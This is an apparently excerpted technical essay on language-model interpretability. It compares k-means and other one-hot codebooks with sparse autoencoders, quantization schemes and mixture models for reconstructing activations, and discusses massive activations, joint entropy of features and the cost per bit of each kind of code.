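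Heimersheim also tried clustering random data and got a score of 70–85%, but he had not checked the code and told readers not to trust the figure. If the data varied equally in all 512 dimensions, that score would be impossible on new activations, because the limit is 3.7%. The score would be plausible if the random data had the same covariance as the real activations, since most of the variance would then be in a few directions. A properly checked run on random data with that covariance would show how much of the k-means score comes from the covariance alone.

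### Massive activations

In many language models, a single direction accounts for most of the variance in activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the first principal component's share of the variance at a middle layer in each of ten models. This share ranged from 70% to 99.9%, and was 97% in GPT-2. For Pythia-70M, they used layer 3, as Heimersheim did. The share there was at least 78%, because the two Gemma models had the lowest shares, 70% and 78%.

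The cause is a small number of tokens with *massive activations*, which have enormous values in a few entries. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* describes tokens, including the first token of every text, whose activations are ten to a hundred times as long as those of any other token. The enormous values are often nearly the same whatever the text is about.

K-means can reproduce this kind of variance with very few centroids. Suppose ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, and the first token in each passage of 128 is at a distance of 30 from the others. The gap adds about 30²/128, or 7, to the total variance, bringing it to about 8. Two centroids, one for first tokens and one for everything else, explain 87% of it. That is as high as Heimersheim's best score, even though the code records only whether a token comes first. The other centroids in the codebook could only help explain the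 remaining 13%.

Heimersheim kept every token position, including the first. In his hybrid method, reproducing the first principal component exactly raised the score at layer 3 by only 0.3 percentage points, to 87.7%, so k-means must already have captured nearly all the variance along that direction. If the component accounted for 78% of the total variance, clustering explained about 44% of the rest, and if it accounted for 85%, clustering explained only 18%. Delisle and Tan measured this share on Wikipedia articles, so it may differ somewhat for Heimersheim's web text.

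The same problem affects SAEs. Delisle and Tan split the unexplained fraction into two parts, where w is the first component's share of the variance:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Their SAEs reproduced the first component almost perfectly, so the total error was close to (1 − w) times the error on everything else, where w is the first component's share of the variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs with 64 active entries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. Across the models they tested, the SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the first component. Scoring k-means on that variance would give a much better comparison with SAEs than scoring it on the total.

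The variance explained on GPT-2 depends heavily on the data. At the layer that Delisle and Tan used, a code that reproduced only the first component would explain 97% of the variance. Engels got less than that with both k-means (87%) and his SAE (95%), presumably because he used a different layer, left out some tokens or calculated the variance differently.

Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough to fix the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%, because other tokens also have massive activations. For a set of published SAEs for Qwen models, Delisle and Tan instead removed activations with extreme lengths, about 0.8% of the data. The unexplained fraction outside the first component had been between 92 and 220 times the total unexplained fraction, and after the removal the two were almost equal.

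### Token identity and model size

Token identity probably explains much of the remaining variance. In Pythia, an activation starts as a vector that depends only on the token, and each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. Before the first layer, a codebook with one centroid per vocabulary entry would reproduce every activation exactly. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, but text uses some far more often than others, so 16,384 centroids could cover most of the tokens in a passage. Later layers add information about the context, so the same token can have many different activations. This may partly explain why k-means did worse at layer 4 than at layer 3.

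Heimersheim inspected the clusters informally and found that they grouped related words and contexts. A more direct test would be to average the activations for each token in the vocabulary and measure how much variance these averages explain. If they explained nearly as much as k-means, the codebook would contain little more than a list of tokens.

One commenter on the experiment doubted that clustering would do as well on larger models. The commenter suggested that small models mostly have features tied to particular tokens, while an activation in a larger model may belong to several clusters at once. Total variance explained is a poor test of this, because on Qwen-2.5-7B a few centroids for the massive activations could explain nearly all the variance even if the codebook represented ordinary tokens badly. The final layer of Pythia-1.4B would be a better place to test it, because the first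 component accounts for only 11% of the variance there.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when the network is untrained. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs explained about as much variance in an untrained copy of Pythia-70M as in the trained model. The untrained copy has learned no features of language, but it still gives each token its own random starting vector, so its activations depend heavily on the current token. K-means could also benefit from this dependence, and running it on the untrained copy would show how much of the 72–87% is due to training.

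## When a one-hot code is enough

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) adds to the evidence that a codebook with one entry per token would describe many activations well. It finds very high cosine similarity, across models and layers, between activations for tokens in context and activations for the same tokens alone. That similarity probably overstates the token's contribution, because a large offset common to all activations makes any two of them look similar. Rumbelow subtracts a fixed centre from every activation for this reason.

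The case against one-hot codes depends on an activation containing several features and on those features combining freely. When either condition fails, a small codebook may be enough.

### Features that never occur together

A layer of m on-off units has 2^m patterns, so it can represent exponentially many features if no two of them ever occur together, but only m features that combine freely, because n such features need 2^n patterns. Olah describes this trade-off between composition and superposition, and adds that decoding mutually exclusive features takes a nonlinear function. Real representations may lie in between, because many features exclude each other, and the combinations that never occur leave patterns free for other features.

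With ten units, the limits are as follows:

| Features active at once | Most features that fit | Patterns in use |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| at most 2 | 44 | 991 |
| at most 3 | 18 | 988 |
| any number | 10 | 1,024 |

A one-hot code needs about 1,000 entries in every row. A sparse sum code has no advantage in the first row and about a hundredfold advantage in the last.

The states of a finite-state machine are an example of features that never occur together, since the machine is always in exactly one state. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) trained a four-layer language model on sequences from a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state had ten randomly chosen successors, all equally likely. The model read the sequences one digit at a time, so it had to infer the current state from pairs of digits.

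The researchers then added codebooks of 10,000 vectors to the model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and to its feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. Each codebook replaced the output of its head or block with the single codebook vector closest to it in direction. The researchers continued training so the model could adapt.

In the last three feedforward blocks, the researchers found codes that fired on the second digit of a particular state, and others that fired on a particular digit following a particular state. The machine allows 686 such pairs of state and digit, but each block has only 128 neurons. The state codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1%. The best single neuron for each state averaged 70.5% when set to find the same share of the state's occurrences as the code did.

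Replacing one state's codes in the feedforward blocks with another's shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the new state's successors. The effect was even stronger for the codes that combined a state with a digit.

The restriction to one code made the model worse. The original model produced valid transitions 96.77% of the time, compared with 63.65% for the version with codebooks throughout. With codebooks on the attention heads alone, the figure was 96.39%. With larger codebooks throughout the model, each adding up 128 codes, it was 95.82%.

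A shortage of codes cannot explain the loss. The best prediction depends only on the current state, or on the previous state and the first digit of the next one, so there are fewer than 800 situations to distinguish. The model did not use most of its codes. The last feedforward block used 247, so some situations had to share a code, and Tamkin and colleagues found that states sharing a code tended to have similar next-digit predictions.

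The experiment also doesn't show that k-means would have worked on the original model. When the researchers froze the model and trained attention codebooks only to reconstruct its activations, valid transitions fell from 96.39% to 43.44%. The attention heads presumably carried more than one piece of information at a time, even though the machine is in only one state at a time. Continued training changed how the model encoded this information so that it fit the codebooks.

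The success of the state codes is consistent with the argument against one-hot codes, because the states do not combine. If the model had to follow two independent machines of this kind at once, it would have to distinguish 10,000 pairs of states. Tracking a state and a digit for each machine would take 686², or 470,596, entries.

### Features that depend on each other

Features can also occur together without combining freely. Two features that are always present together, at proportional strengths, produce no more combinations than one feature would. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) points out that it is also impossible to distinguish the two using the activations alone.

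With partial dependence, the relevant quantity is the *joint entropy* of the features, which is the average number of bits needed to specify the whole combination:

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

Here c runs over the combinations of active features, and p(c) is the frequency of c. To identify every combination, a codebook must convey H bits, and a region number conveys at most log₂ K bits, so K must be at least 2^H. If all the combinations that occur are equally common, 2^H equals the number of combinations. If some are rare, identifying all of them takes more than 2^H entries, but leaving out the rarest adds little to the average error.

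The joint entropy equals the sum of the features' separate entropies only if the features are independent. Otherwise it is smaller, sometimes much smaller. Suppose there are 4 broad categories, each with 4 subcategories, and each subcategory has 4 specific topics, for 84 features. Every activation contains one feature from each level, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, a sequence that Peng and colleagues found among the features of a real SAE. If the 64 topics are equally common, the joint entropy is 6 bits, and 64 centroids reproduce every activation exactly if each feature's strength is fixed. The separate entropies of the 84 features add up to about 16 bits, the entropy of about 69,000 equally common combinations.

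In this case the one-hot code has fewer entries than there are features. But adding a second, independent hierarchy of the same size raises the number of combinations to 64², or 4,096, while the number of features only doubles to 168. A third raises the number of combinations to 262,144, with 252 features. The number of centroids still grows exponentially, but with the number of independent groups rather than the number of features.

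Ordinary correlations reduce the count much less than a strict hierarchy does. For example, two features that are each present half the time and agree 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.8. Their joint entropy is 1.47 bits, compared with 2 bits if they were independent, so the correlation removes only about a quarter of the entropy.

The earlier example of 50 active features out of 16,384 would need far more dependence between features for a codebook to be practical. Its combinations have 486 bits of entropy. If dependence removed 90% of that, about 49 bits would remain, and identifying the combinations would still take about 4 × 10¹⁴ centroids. Dependence would have to remove 97% of the entropy for 16,384 centroids to be enough.

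### How correlation changes the directions

Correlation can also change where a network puts its features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* studies this with lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Each of 10,000 words is a feature, either present or absent, and a small autoencoder is trained to compress each list into fewer dimensions and recover it.

When features are independent, overlap between their directions is mostly noise that the network has to filter out. When features are correlated, overlap can help. For example, "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so the network gains by giving the two words similar directions. The network could almost never recover words related to the Beatles when they were presented alone, but it recovered them much better in context. In 81% of passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of that word.

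Related words formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions, but the clustering weakened with 800. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models, restored it. The months formed a circle because each month occurs most often with its neighbours in the calendar.

K-means scores better when features from the same topic have similar directions. Suppose there are many equally common topics, each with many features, and each activation contains five features of strength 1 from a single topic. If all the feature directions are perpendicular, one centroid per topic explains almost none of the variance. Now suppose that directions within a topic have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and those from different topics are still perpendicular. Each direction is then an equal mix of a shared topic direction and a direction of its own. The shared parts of the five features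 add up, so one centroid per topic explains about 83% of the variance.

Both cases have the same number of combinations, and the topic centroids do not identify the five features in either. Correlated directions can therefore produce high variance explained even if features within a topic combine freely.

The autoencoder kept information about individual words. In the version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, by the fairly loose standard of explaining at least half of each word's variance. Another 4,073 words met this standard only with the help of the ReLU. Replacing an activation with a topic average would lose much of this information. However, these were word lists in a toy network, and a language model's activations have uses besides recovering which words are present.

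### Narrow domains and coarse purposes

Restricting the data to one kind of text also reduces the number of combinations. If every input is a Python program, features for the programming language are constant and contribute no entropy. Some features that vary in general text never appear.

Rumbelow applied Exemplar Partitioning to three narrow sources: school mathematics problems, short programming problems and chat transcripts. She used Gemma-2-2B with a coarse distance threshold, set from general text so that about 8% of pairs of activations were closer than the threshold. Each dictionary stopped growing at fewer than 100 regions:

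| Layer | Code | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 | 50 | 58 |
| 12 | 42 | 62 | 73 |
| 20 | 42 | 54 | 89 |

General text gave 325 regions at layer 12 with a threshold set the same way. The narrow sources seem to occupy less of the space. The chat dictionary grew with depth, while the code dictionary hardly changed.

But these domains may contain more than a few dozen combinations, because at this threshold, activations that differ only in lighter features fall into the same region. The dictionary of 20,295 regions described earlier came from general text at the same layer, with a threshold that only 1% of pairs fell below.

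The stopping rule is also weak. One batch without a new region shows that new regions have become rare but not how many remain. Suppose 1,000 regions are still missing and each has a one in ten million chance of appearing at each token. A batch of 16,384 independent activations would miss all of them about one time in five. Batches from the narrow sources were smaller because their texts were shorter, so they could miss even more.

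In an earlier run with a coarser threshold, the chat and mathematics dictionaries at layer 12 were still growing at the limit of 200,000 activations. With the finer threshold, they stopped after 46,804 and 75,530 activations. A finer threshold should produce new regions for longer, so the stopping rule probably caused the early stops, unless other settings differed between the runs. Rumbelow says she has not tested longer stopping windows and cautions that the rule does not guarantee future inputs will fit the existing regions.

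A one-hot code may also be enough if the analyst only wants to know about one prominent property. Rumbelow clustered the final-token activations of 1,176 harmful requests and as many ordinary ones, using about 160 regions per model. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at the layer where each separated the two kinds best, 99% and 100% of the harmful requests fell into regions that contained no ordinary ones. With k-means on word counts, using 161 clusters, the figure was only 27%. The regions could differ in other features without making this distinction less reliable.

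The same regions were much less useful for predicting whether the model would refuse. Llama complied with 78 of the harmful requests, and 75 of those were in regions that contained only harmful requests. Gemma complied with 34, including 32 in such regions. A codebook that is adequate for one property may therefore be of little use for another, even when the two usually occur together.

A one-hot code can be enough in a narrow domain, where fewer features vary and the assumption that they combine freely is weaker. It can also be enough for a coarse purpose, which doesn't require low distortion, even if the features do combine freely. In both cases, a small one-hot codebook still can't accurately describe many independently varying features.

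### How far real features combine

We would need to estimate the joint entropy of a language model's features to know whether a one-hot code could work on general text. Nobody has a complete list of those features, so researchers usually study the entries of an SAE dictionary instead, which they call *latents* to distinguish them from the network's own features.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom recorded which latents were active on the same token in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2, the average number of latents active above a threshold levelled off at about 30 per token as the dictionary grew. They also compared each pair's co-occurrence rate to the rate expected if the two latents were independent, which is the product of their separate frequencies. Many pairs co-occurred much less often than expected. Some co-occurred more often, but these became less common in larger dictionaries.

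They also found small groups of latents that combined in an orderly way. In the first layer of GPT-2, seven latents each responded to one day of the week. An eighth looked like another Tuesday latent when examined alone, but in combination with the others it marked day names without a leading space. The eight latents together covered 14 combinations of day and spacing. In Gemma, latents for "some of" and "all of" were active together on phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of", and their relative strengths matched the quantity. A one-hot code would need a series of entries to represent those gradations.

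*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the dependence between two latents by their mutual information, adjusted for each latent's entropy. Linking the most dependent 1% of pairs gave 814 groups of at least four latents. A method that always keeps the top 1% would find groups even if every link were weak, so this number is not evidence of strong dependence.

A more basic limit of pairwise measurements is that pairwise independence does not imply high joint entropy. Take ten independent coin tosses and define a feature for every nonempty subset of them, present when the subset contains an odd number of heads. Any two of the resulting 1,023 features are exactly independent, yet the ten tosses determine them all, so only 1,024 combinations of features can occur. These features are much less sparse than those in the linear superposition hypothesis.

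The dictionary also affects the result. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the standard SAE objective discourages latents that fire only when another latent is active. The objective tends to replace "dog" and "labrador" with "labrador" and "other dogs", which are mutually exclusive. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, Dorrell tested 3,700 latents on the kind of text it was trained on and found no pair that violated the condition he had derived.

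With unlimited entries, the same objective leads to a one-hot code with a variable magnitude. Two perpendicular latents at strength 1 incur a total penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing along their sum incurs √2, or about 1.41. The best dictionary therefore has one entry for each activation, or for each group of activations that point in the same direction. Low co-occurrence between latents in a very large SAE could therefore come from the objective rather than the network.

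Other training choices also change how often latents occur together. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty that reduces this co-occurrence while keeping the average number of active latents at 64. Reconstruction error rises by 9.3%.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs that fix the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths. They used two text embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, and dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary. The larger dictionaries kept roughly as many broad features as the smaller ones and added narrower features, whereas k-means clusters only got smaller as their number increased. We would expect this if broad and narrow features can be present together.

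The largest dictionary for one of the models contained 114,762 pairs in which one feature appeared to be a special case of another, or nearly one pair per feature. Hierarchy is therefore common. But there are about 8.6 billion possible pairs, so we can infer little from these pairs alone about how freely most features combine.

Making a description more specific can switch off some of the latents that were active before. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" with versions that added up to five adjectives. If the latents worked like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" would keep those for "shovel" and add those for "yellow". This happened in a toy model with known features when the SAE was large enough, but in real language models some of the noun's latents switched off. Bolik and colleagues conclude that SAE latents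 do not combine as simple lists of properties. This does not help a one-hot code, which would still have to represent a different combination of latents for each phrase.

Counting repeated combinations of active features would be a more direct test. Two randomly chosen activations have exactly the same active features with probability at least 2^(−H), where H is the joint entropy in bits, so rare matches imply a high H. A million activations form about 500 billion pairs. If no pair matched, H would probably be above 37 bits, and a one-hot code would need more than 100 billion entries to identify every combination.

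Such a count would have to ignore latents that turn on and off without affecting the model, since each change would otherwise be counted as a new combination. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations with chosen correlations, hierarchies and mutually exclusive features, so researchers could use it to calibrate the count against a known answer before applying it to a language model.

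## How adding several codes together avoids the blow-up

K-means describes each activation with a single codebook entry, with its coefficient fixed at 1. Gain-shape vector quantization lets the coefficient vary but still uses only one entry, so it needs an entry for every combination of features. Allowing several entries avoids the exponential growth in codebook size, even if every coefficient stays at 1. Suppose an analyst has G codebooks with m entries each and describes an activation by adding one entry from each codebook. The Gm stored vectors can form $m^G$ different sums, enough for every combination of G attributes with m values each.

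Engineers who compress data have two standard ways of building such codebooks, called product quantization and residual quantization.

### Product and residual quantization

Each colour word from earlier combines one of four colours at strength 3, one of two languages at strength 2 and one of two grammatical roles at strength 1. Suppose for now that the eight directions are the eight coordinates of the activation, so that a French red noun is (3, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0).

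*Product quantization* cuts every activation into chunks and clusters each chunk separately. With two chunks of four numbers, it works like this:

1. The first chunk, (3, 0, 0, 0), contains only the colour. It takes four different values across the data, so k-means with four centroids reproduces it exactly.
2. The second chunk, (2, 0, 1, 0), contains the language and the role. It also takes four values, and another four centroids reproduce it.
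3. The code for an activation is a pair of numbers, one for the nearest entry in each codebook. Joining the two entries end to end gives back the activation.

Eight half-length vectors now reproduce all sixteen combinations, whereas k-means needs sixteen full-length centroids. Joining the chunks is the same as adding them if we fill the missing half of each with zeros. The squared distance is the sum of the squared distances in the two chunks, so we can always find the nearest of the sixteen sums by choosing the nearest entry in each chunk separately.

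The saving depends on how the features line up with the two chunks, and a network need not keep colour in the first half of its activations. If we rotate the eight directions so that every coordinate contains a little of each feature, each chunk will generally take sixteen different values. The two codebooks then need sixteen half-length vectors each, which is as many numbers as the original sixteen centroids contain, so nothing is saved.

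*Residual quantization* doesn't cut the activation, so a rotation makes no difference to it:

1. Run k-means with four centroids on the whole activations. As before, this gives one centroid per colour, with the language and the role averaged.
2. Subtract from every activation its own centroid. A French red noun leaves the remainder $(d_{\text{French}} - d_{\text{English}}) + \tfrac12(d_{\text{noun}} - d_{\text{adjective}})$. A French blue noun leaves exactly the same remainder, because the colour has cancelled.
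3. Pool the remainders and run k-means on them with two centroids. These are $d_{\text{French}} - d_{\text{English}}$ and its negative. Subtract again.
4. Only the role is left, and a third codebook with two entries removes it.

The distortion is 2.5 after the first codebook, 0.5 after the second and zero after the third. K-means reached the same errors with 4, 8 and 16 centroids, because it had to split every region again to resolve the next attribute. With added codes, each further attribute requires two more vectors, for a total of eight.

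The example works perfectly because the remainders follow the same pattern in every region. If language had strength 2 in red words but only 1 in blue words, the two language entries would have to use a strength somewhere in between. The procedure is also greedy, in that a later codebook can't undo a bad choice made with an earlier one.

### The cost per bit

Freely chosen centroids can use bits at least as well as sums of codes. Both take $G\log_2 m$ bits. We could start k-means from the $m^G$ sums, and neither step of the algorithm can raise the distortion, so the resulting centroids would be at least as good on the same data.

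An unrestricted codebook can even need fewer bits if the features depend on each other. Suppose there are two attributes with 16 values each, but only 16 of the 256 pairs ever occur. K-means then needs 16 centroids, which take 4 bits to index. Two codebooks of 16 entries each use 8 bits, because they can also represent the 240 pairs that never occur.

The sum code needs far less storage and data than an unrestricted codebook with the same number of bits. With eight codebooks of 256 entries, it uses 64 bits and stores 2,048 vectors. An unrestricted 64-bit codebook would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ centroids, too many to store or to collect activations for. If the entries in each codebook are equally common, one activation in 256 provides evidence about any given entry, whatever the other seven codes are. Each entry can also keep its meaning across combinations. In the colour example, the French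 entry is the same vector for red words and blue words, so it needs only one label.

K-means and SAE codes can carry very different amounts of information even when their dictionaries are the same size. With 16,384 entries each, the k-means region number carries at most 14 bits, while a list of 50 active SAE entries carries up to 486. If the SAE reconstructs better, that shows a small dictionary can represent a lot when its entries are combined, but the comparison does not hold the amount of information equal.

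### Codebook Features in language models

Tamkin and colleagues could use one code at a time in their finite-state-machine experiment because the machine's states never combine. For ordinary text, they replaced each component's output with the unweighted sum of the k codes closest to it in direction, all from the same codebook.

One code chosen from 10,000 carries 14 bits, eight carry 91, and a hundred carry 804. A one-hot codebook would need about 2.5 × 10²⁷ entries to match eight codes. Even a hundred codes are a severe restriction, since the original activations take 16,384 bits when stored as 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each.

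The larger of their two language models was a 24-layer version of Pythia with 410 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. Its accuracy at predicting the next token was as follows:

| Location of codebooks | Codes added together | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 50.5% |
| attention heads | 8 per head | 46.7% |
| attention heads | 64 per head | 48.4% |
| feedforward blocks | 100 per block | 42.5% |
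| feedforward blocks, in 16 chunks | 64 per chunk | 48.5% |

With eight codes per head, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary fine-tuned model with 160 million parameters (46.8%). A one-layer model trained on children's stories lost less accuracy, falling from 59.3% to 57.9% with eight codes per head, and lost none with a hundred codes in its feedforward block.

The last row of the table is a form of product quantization, and its improvement over the row above is less impressive than it looks. Each chunk of 64 numbers is a sum of 64 codes, so the description is no longer sparse. If every chunk had the default 10,000 codes, the block would transmit about 8,900 bits, more than twice the number needed to store its 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each. The codebooks' learning rate was also ten times higher, which accounts for 4 to 5 points of that model's accuracy.

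As with the finite-state machine, the codebooks depend on fine-tuning the network along with them. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the Wikipedia model and trained the attention codebooks only to reconstruct its activations, accuracy was 28.4%, compared with 46.2% for the fine-tuned version in the same tests.

Some codes recur across combinations. The researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some text, and found several associated with a topic such as football. In each attention head that had a football code, they used it to replace only the least similar of the eight active codes. The share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5%. Filling all eight places with football codes raised it to 95%. A one-hot code can't be partly edited in this way, because replacing its only active entry leaves nothing of the original. However, the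 researchers measured the effect by counting keywords, which does not show how much of the rest of the text survived. In a summary for the Stanford AI Lab, they also say that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance.

### Free choice and graded strengths

An SAE relaxes the remaining restrictions by letting both the number of active entries and their strengths vary.

| Code | Entries per activation | Which entries | Strengths |
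|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | any | fixed |
| Gain-shape quantization | 1 | any | free |
| Product or residual quantization | G | one from each codebook | fixed |
| Codebook Features | k | any k from one codebook | fixed |
| Sparse autoencoder | varies | any | free, never negative |

If there are ten attributes with four values each, and each value can occur at eight different strengths, a sum code with free strengths needs 40 vectors. With fixed strengths, it needs a separate entry for every level, or 320 in total. K-means also allows only one entry per input, so it needs a centroid for every combination, which is 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Fixing the strengths makes the dictionary eight times as large, while the limit of one entry makes the number of centroids grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

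Tamkin and colleagues see advantages in codes having a fixed strength. A code is either on or off, whereas the strength of a direction could reflect how intense a property is or how confident the network is that it's present. Weakly active directions can also carry information that people miss when they look only at the strongest examples. The researchers share the worry that on-off codes poorly suit graded properties such as sentiment, but suggest that a network could activate several codes or use different codes for different levels.

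### Interference and recovery

A one-hot code has only one entry on at a time, so its entries can't interfere with each other. Entries in a sum code can interfere, and the amount of interference depends on the number of active features and the number of dimensions.

Suppose that 16,384 features have random directions in 512 dimensions, and 50 of them are active at strength 1. Two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√512, or 0.044, in size. But the overlaps with 50 active features add up to a typical error of √(50/512), or 0.31, when we project the activation onto any one feature's direction. If we count a feature as present whenever its projection exceeds one half, we will miss two or three of the 50 and wrongly include about 900 of the others. In 4,096 dimensions the typical error is 0.11, and the same threshold gives a false positive in only about one activation in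 twenty.

Better methods estimate the features jointly. Once feature 1 is known to be active, they can subtract its contribution from all the other projections. For random directions, the theory of compressed sensing gives the number of dimensions at which such methods can succeed:

$$d \gtrsim s\,\log\frac{F}{s}$$

The sign ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". For 50 active features out of 16,384, the right-hand side is about 290. The earlier estimate of roughly 500 dimensions comes from the same condition with a different constant. Doubling the total number of features to 32,768 adds about 35 to the right-hand side, while doubling the number active at once instead adds about 220. Superposition therefore needs few extra dimensions to represent more features, but many more to have more of them active together.

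The condition assumes that we already know the directions, and it doesn't guarantee that a fast method will find the right features. Simpler guarantees, based on the largest overlap between any two directions, cover far fewer active features. Even if 16,384 directions were spread as evenly as possible over 512 dimensions, those guarantees would cover at most 11.

The Stanford AI Lab's account of its K-SVD work gives a different rule, in which the number of recoverable features per activation grows with the square of the dimension. Taken literally, this rule would allow more active features than dimensions once the dimension is large enough. The account probably reverses the simple guarantee, which requires the dimension to grow with the square of the number of active features.

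Thresholding the projections is less crude than the 900 false positives suggest. Denil (2012), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, showed that it is an approximate solution to non-negative sparse coding, which looks for coefficients z ≥ 0 that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert Wz - x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

where the columns of W are the dictionary entries and λ sets the penalty on the coefficients. A standard way to solve this is to start from z = 0 and repeatedly take a step that reduces the squared error, subtract the penalty, and set negative values to zero. At z = 0 the direction of steepest improvement is $W^\top x$, the list of projections. With a step size of one, the first step gives

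$$z = \max(0,\; W^\top x - \lambda)$$

This is the thresholded projection. Later steps would remove the interference between entries that the first step activated. The encoder of a basic SAE has the same form, with a learned matrix in place of $W^\top$ and a learned threshold for each entry, so it also has only one step to deal with interference.

### Centroids as directions

If the limit of one entry does the damage, the centroids themselves may still be useful. The centroid formula shows how. Suppose that all features have the same statistics, and an activation falls into region i whenever feature i is its strongest. The centroid of region i then has some average weight a on feature i and a smaller weight b on every other feature:

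$$c_i = (a-b)\,d_i + b\sum_j d_j$$

The second term is the same for every centroid. Subtracting it leaves a multiple of $d_i$, the direction of a single feature. The region number alone would describe an activation with 50 features very poorly, but the codebook would contain every feature direction.

Whether k-means finds such regions depends on the data. Independent component analysis (ICA) treats data as a sum of components whose strengths vary independently, and tries to find their directions. In *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse*, Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) show that k-means and similar algorithms can also find these directions if the components are sparse and the data have been whitened, meaning rescaled so that the variance is the same in every direction. Intuitively, sparse components put much of the data near a set of separate axes, and the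 centroids end up along those axes. Without whitening, k-means would place its centroids along the components with the most variance. Standard ICA has no more components than dimensions, so this result doesn't show what happens in superposition.

In image experiments by Coates and Ng, a gain-shape dictionary gave much better accuracy with a sparse code that used several entries than with its own one-entry code. Thresholded projections onto all 1,600 entries matched the sparse code's accuracy of 78.9%. On NORB, a set of images of toys against cluttered backgrounds, the thresholded code scored 92.6%, which closed only about half the gap between the one-entry code (90.9%) and sparse coding (94.1%).

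A dictionary of 1,600 randomly chosen image patches, with no learning, reached 78.1% on the first task with the same thresholded code, so clustering's accuracy doesn't show that it had found the true components of the images. Denil also found that how well a code solved the sparse coding problem was surprisingly unrelated to how well it worked for classification.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) also treated centroids as directions in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They ran k-means on an early, 256-neuron layer of an image classifier, collected the five images that most activated each centroid's direction, and used another vision network to measure how similar those images were to each other. By this measure, the centroids were more interpretable than single neurons or the directions of an SAE. The centroids scored −0.0159 on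 average and the SAE directions −0.0188 (in arbitrary units, where higher is better).

However, the measure is biased towards conjunctions. The five best images for "red circle" will look more alike than the five best for "red", even if red is a feature of the network and red circle is only a combination. In untrained versions of the network, clusters were also more interpretable than neurons, so part of the clusters' advantage comes from the images and the architecture rather than from training.

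Adding the several nearest k-means centroids does not give a good sum code, because near neighbours mostly repeat the same features. In a codebook with all sixteen colour words, the three centroids closest to a French red noun are its own, the French red adjective and the English red noun. Adding them gives red at three times its proper strength and mixes in English. Averaging them does not help, because the average is further from the activation than the first centroid alone. Residual quantization avoids this by subtracting the first centroid from the activation before looking for the second.

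### One region plus a local offset

A *mixture of factor analysers* keeps the one-hot choice of region but adds a short list of graded directions within it. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied this older statistical method to language models. An activation in region k is modelled as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, z lists their strengths, and ε is noise. The strengths have a standard Gaussian distribution, and the noise is independent across coordinates, with diagonal covariance matrix Ψ. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud with covariance $C_k = W_kW_k^\top + \Psi$, and a fraction $\pi_k$ of the activations belongs to it.

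To describe a new activation, the method first computes the probability that each cloud produced it:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal N(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}$$

It then estimates the local strengths,

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1}\, W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k)$$

and reconstructs the activation as $\sum_k R_k(x)\,(\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k)$. Usually one region has nearly all the probability, so the description amounts to a region and its local strengths.

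Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with roughly 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, on 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One region in Llama is centred on the word "National". Its centre promotes words such as "Museum" and "Institute", and its local directions include one for sports leagues and another for government committees.

In the colour example, four regions with two local directions each would cover all sixteen combinations. That takes twelve vectors, compared with sixteen for k-means and eight for a sum code. The mixture needs more vectors than the sum code because it stores a separate English-to-French direction for each colour. With many heavy features that vary independently, the mixture would still need a region for each of their combinations, and the ten local directions could represent only some of the lighter features.

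Local directions still reduce the error a lot. The figures below are mean squared errors on Wikipedia text and are comparable only within a row.

| Model and layer | K-means, 1,000 | K-means, 32,000 | Mixture, 1,000 | Mixture, 32,000 | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 1.530 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, 18 | 7.629 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama, 8 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
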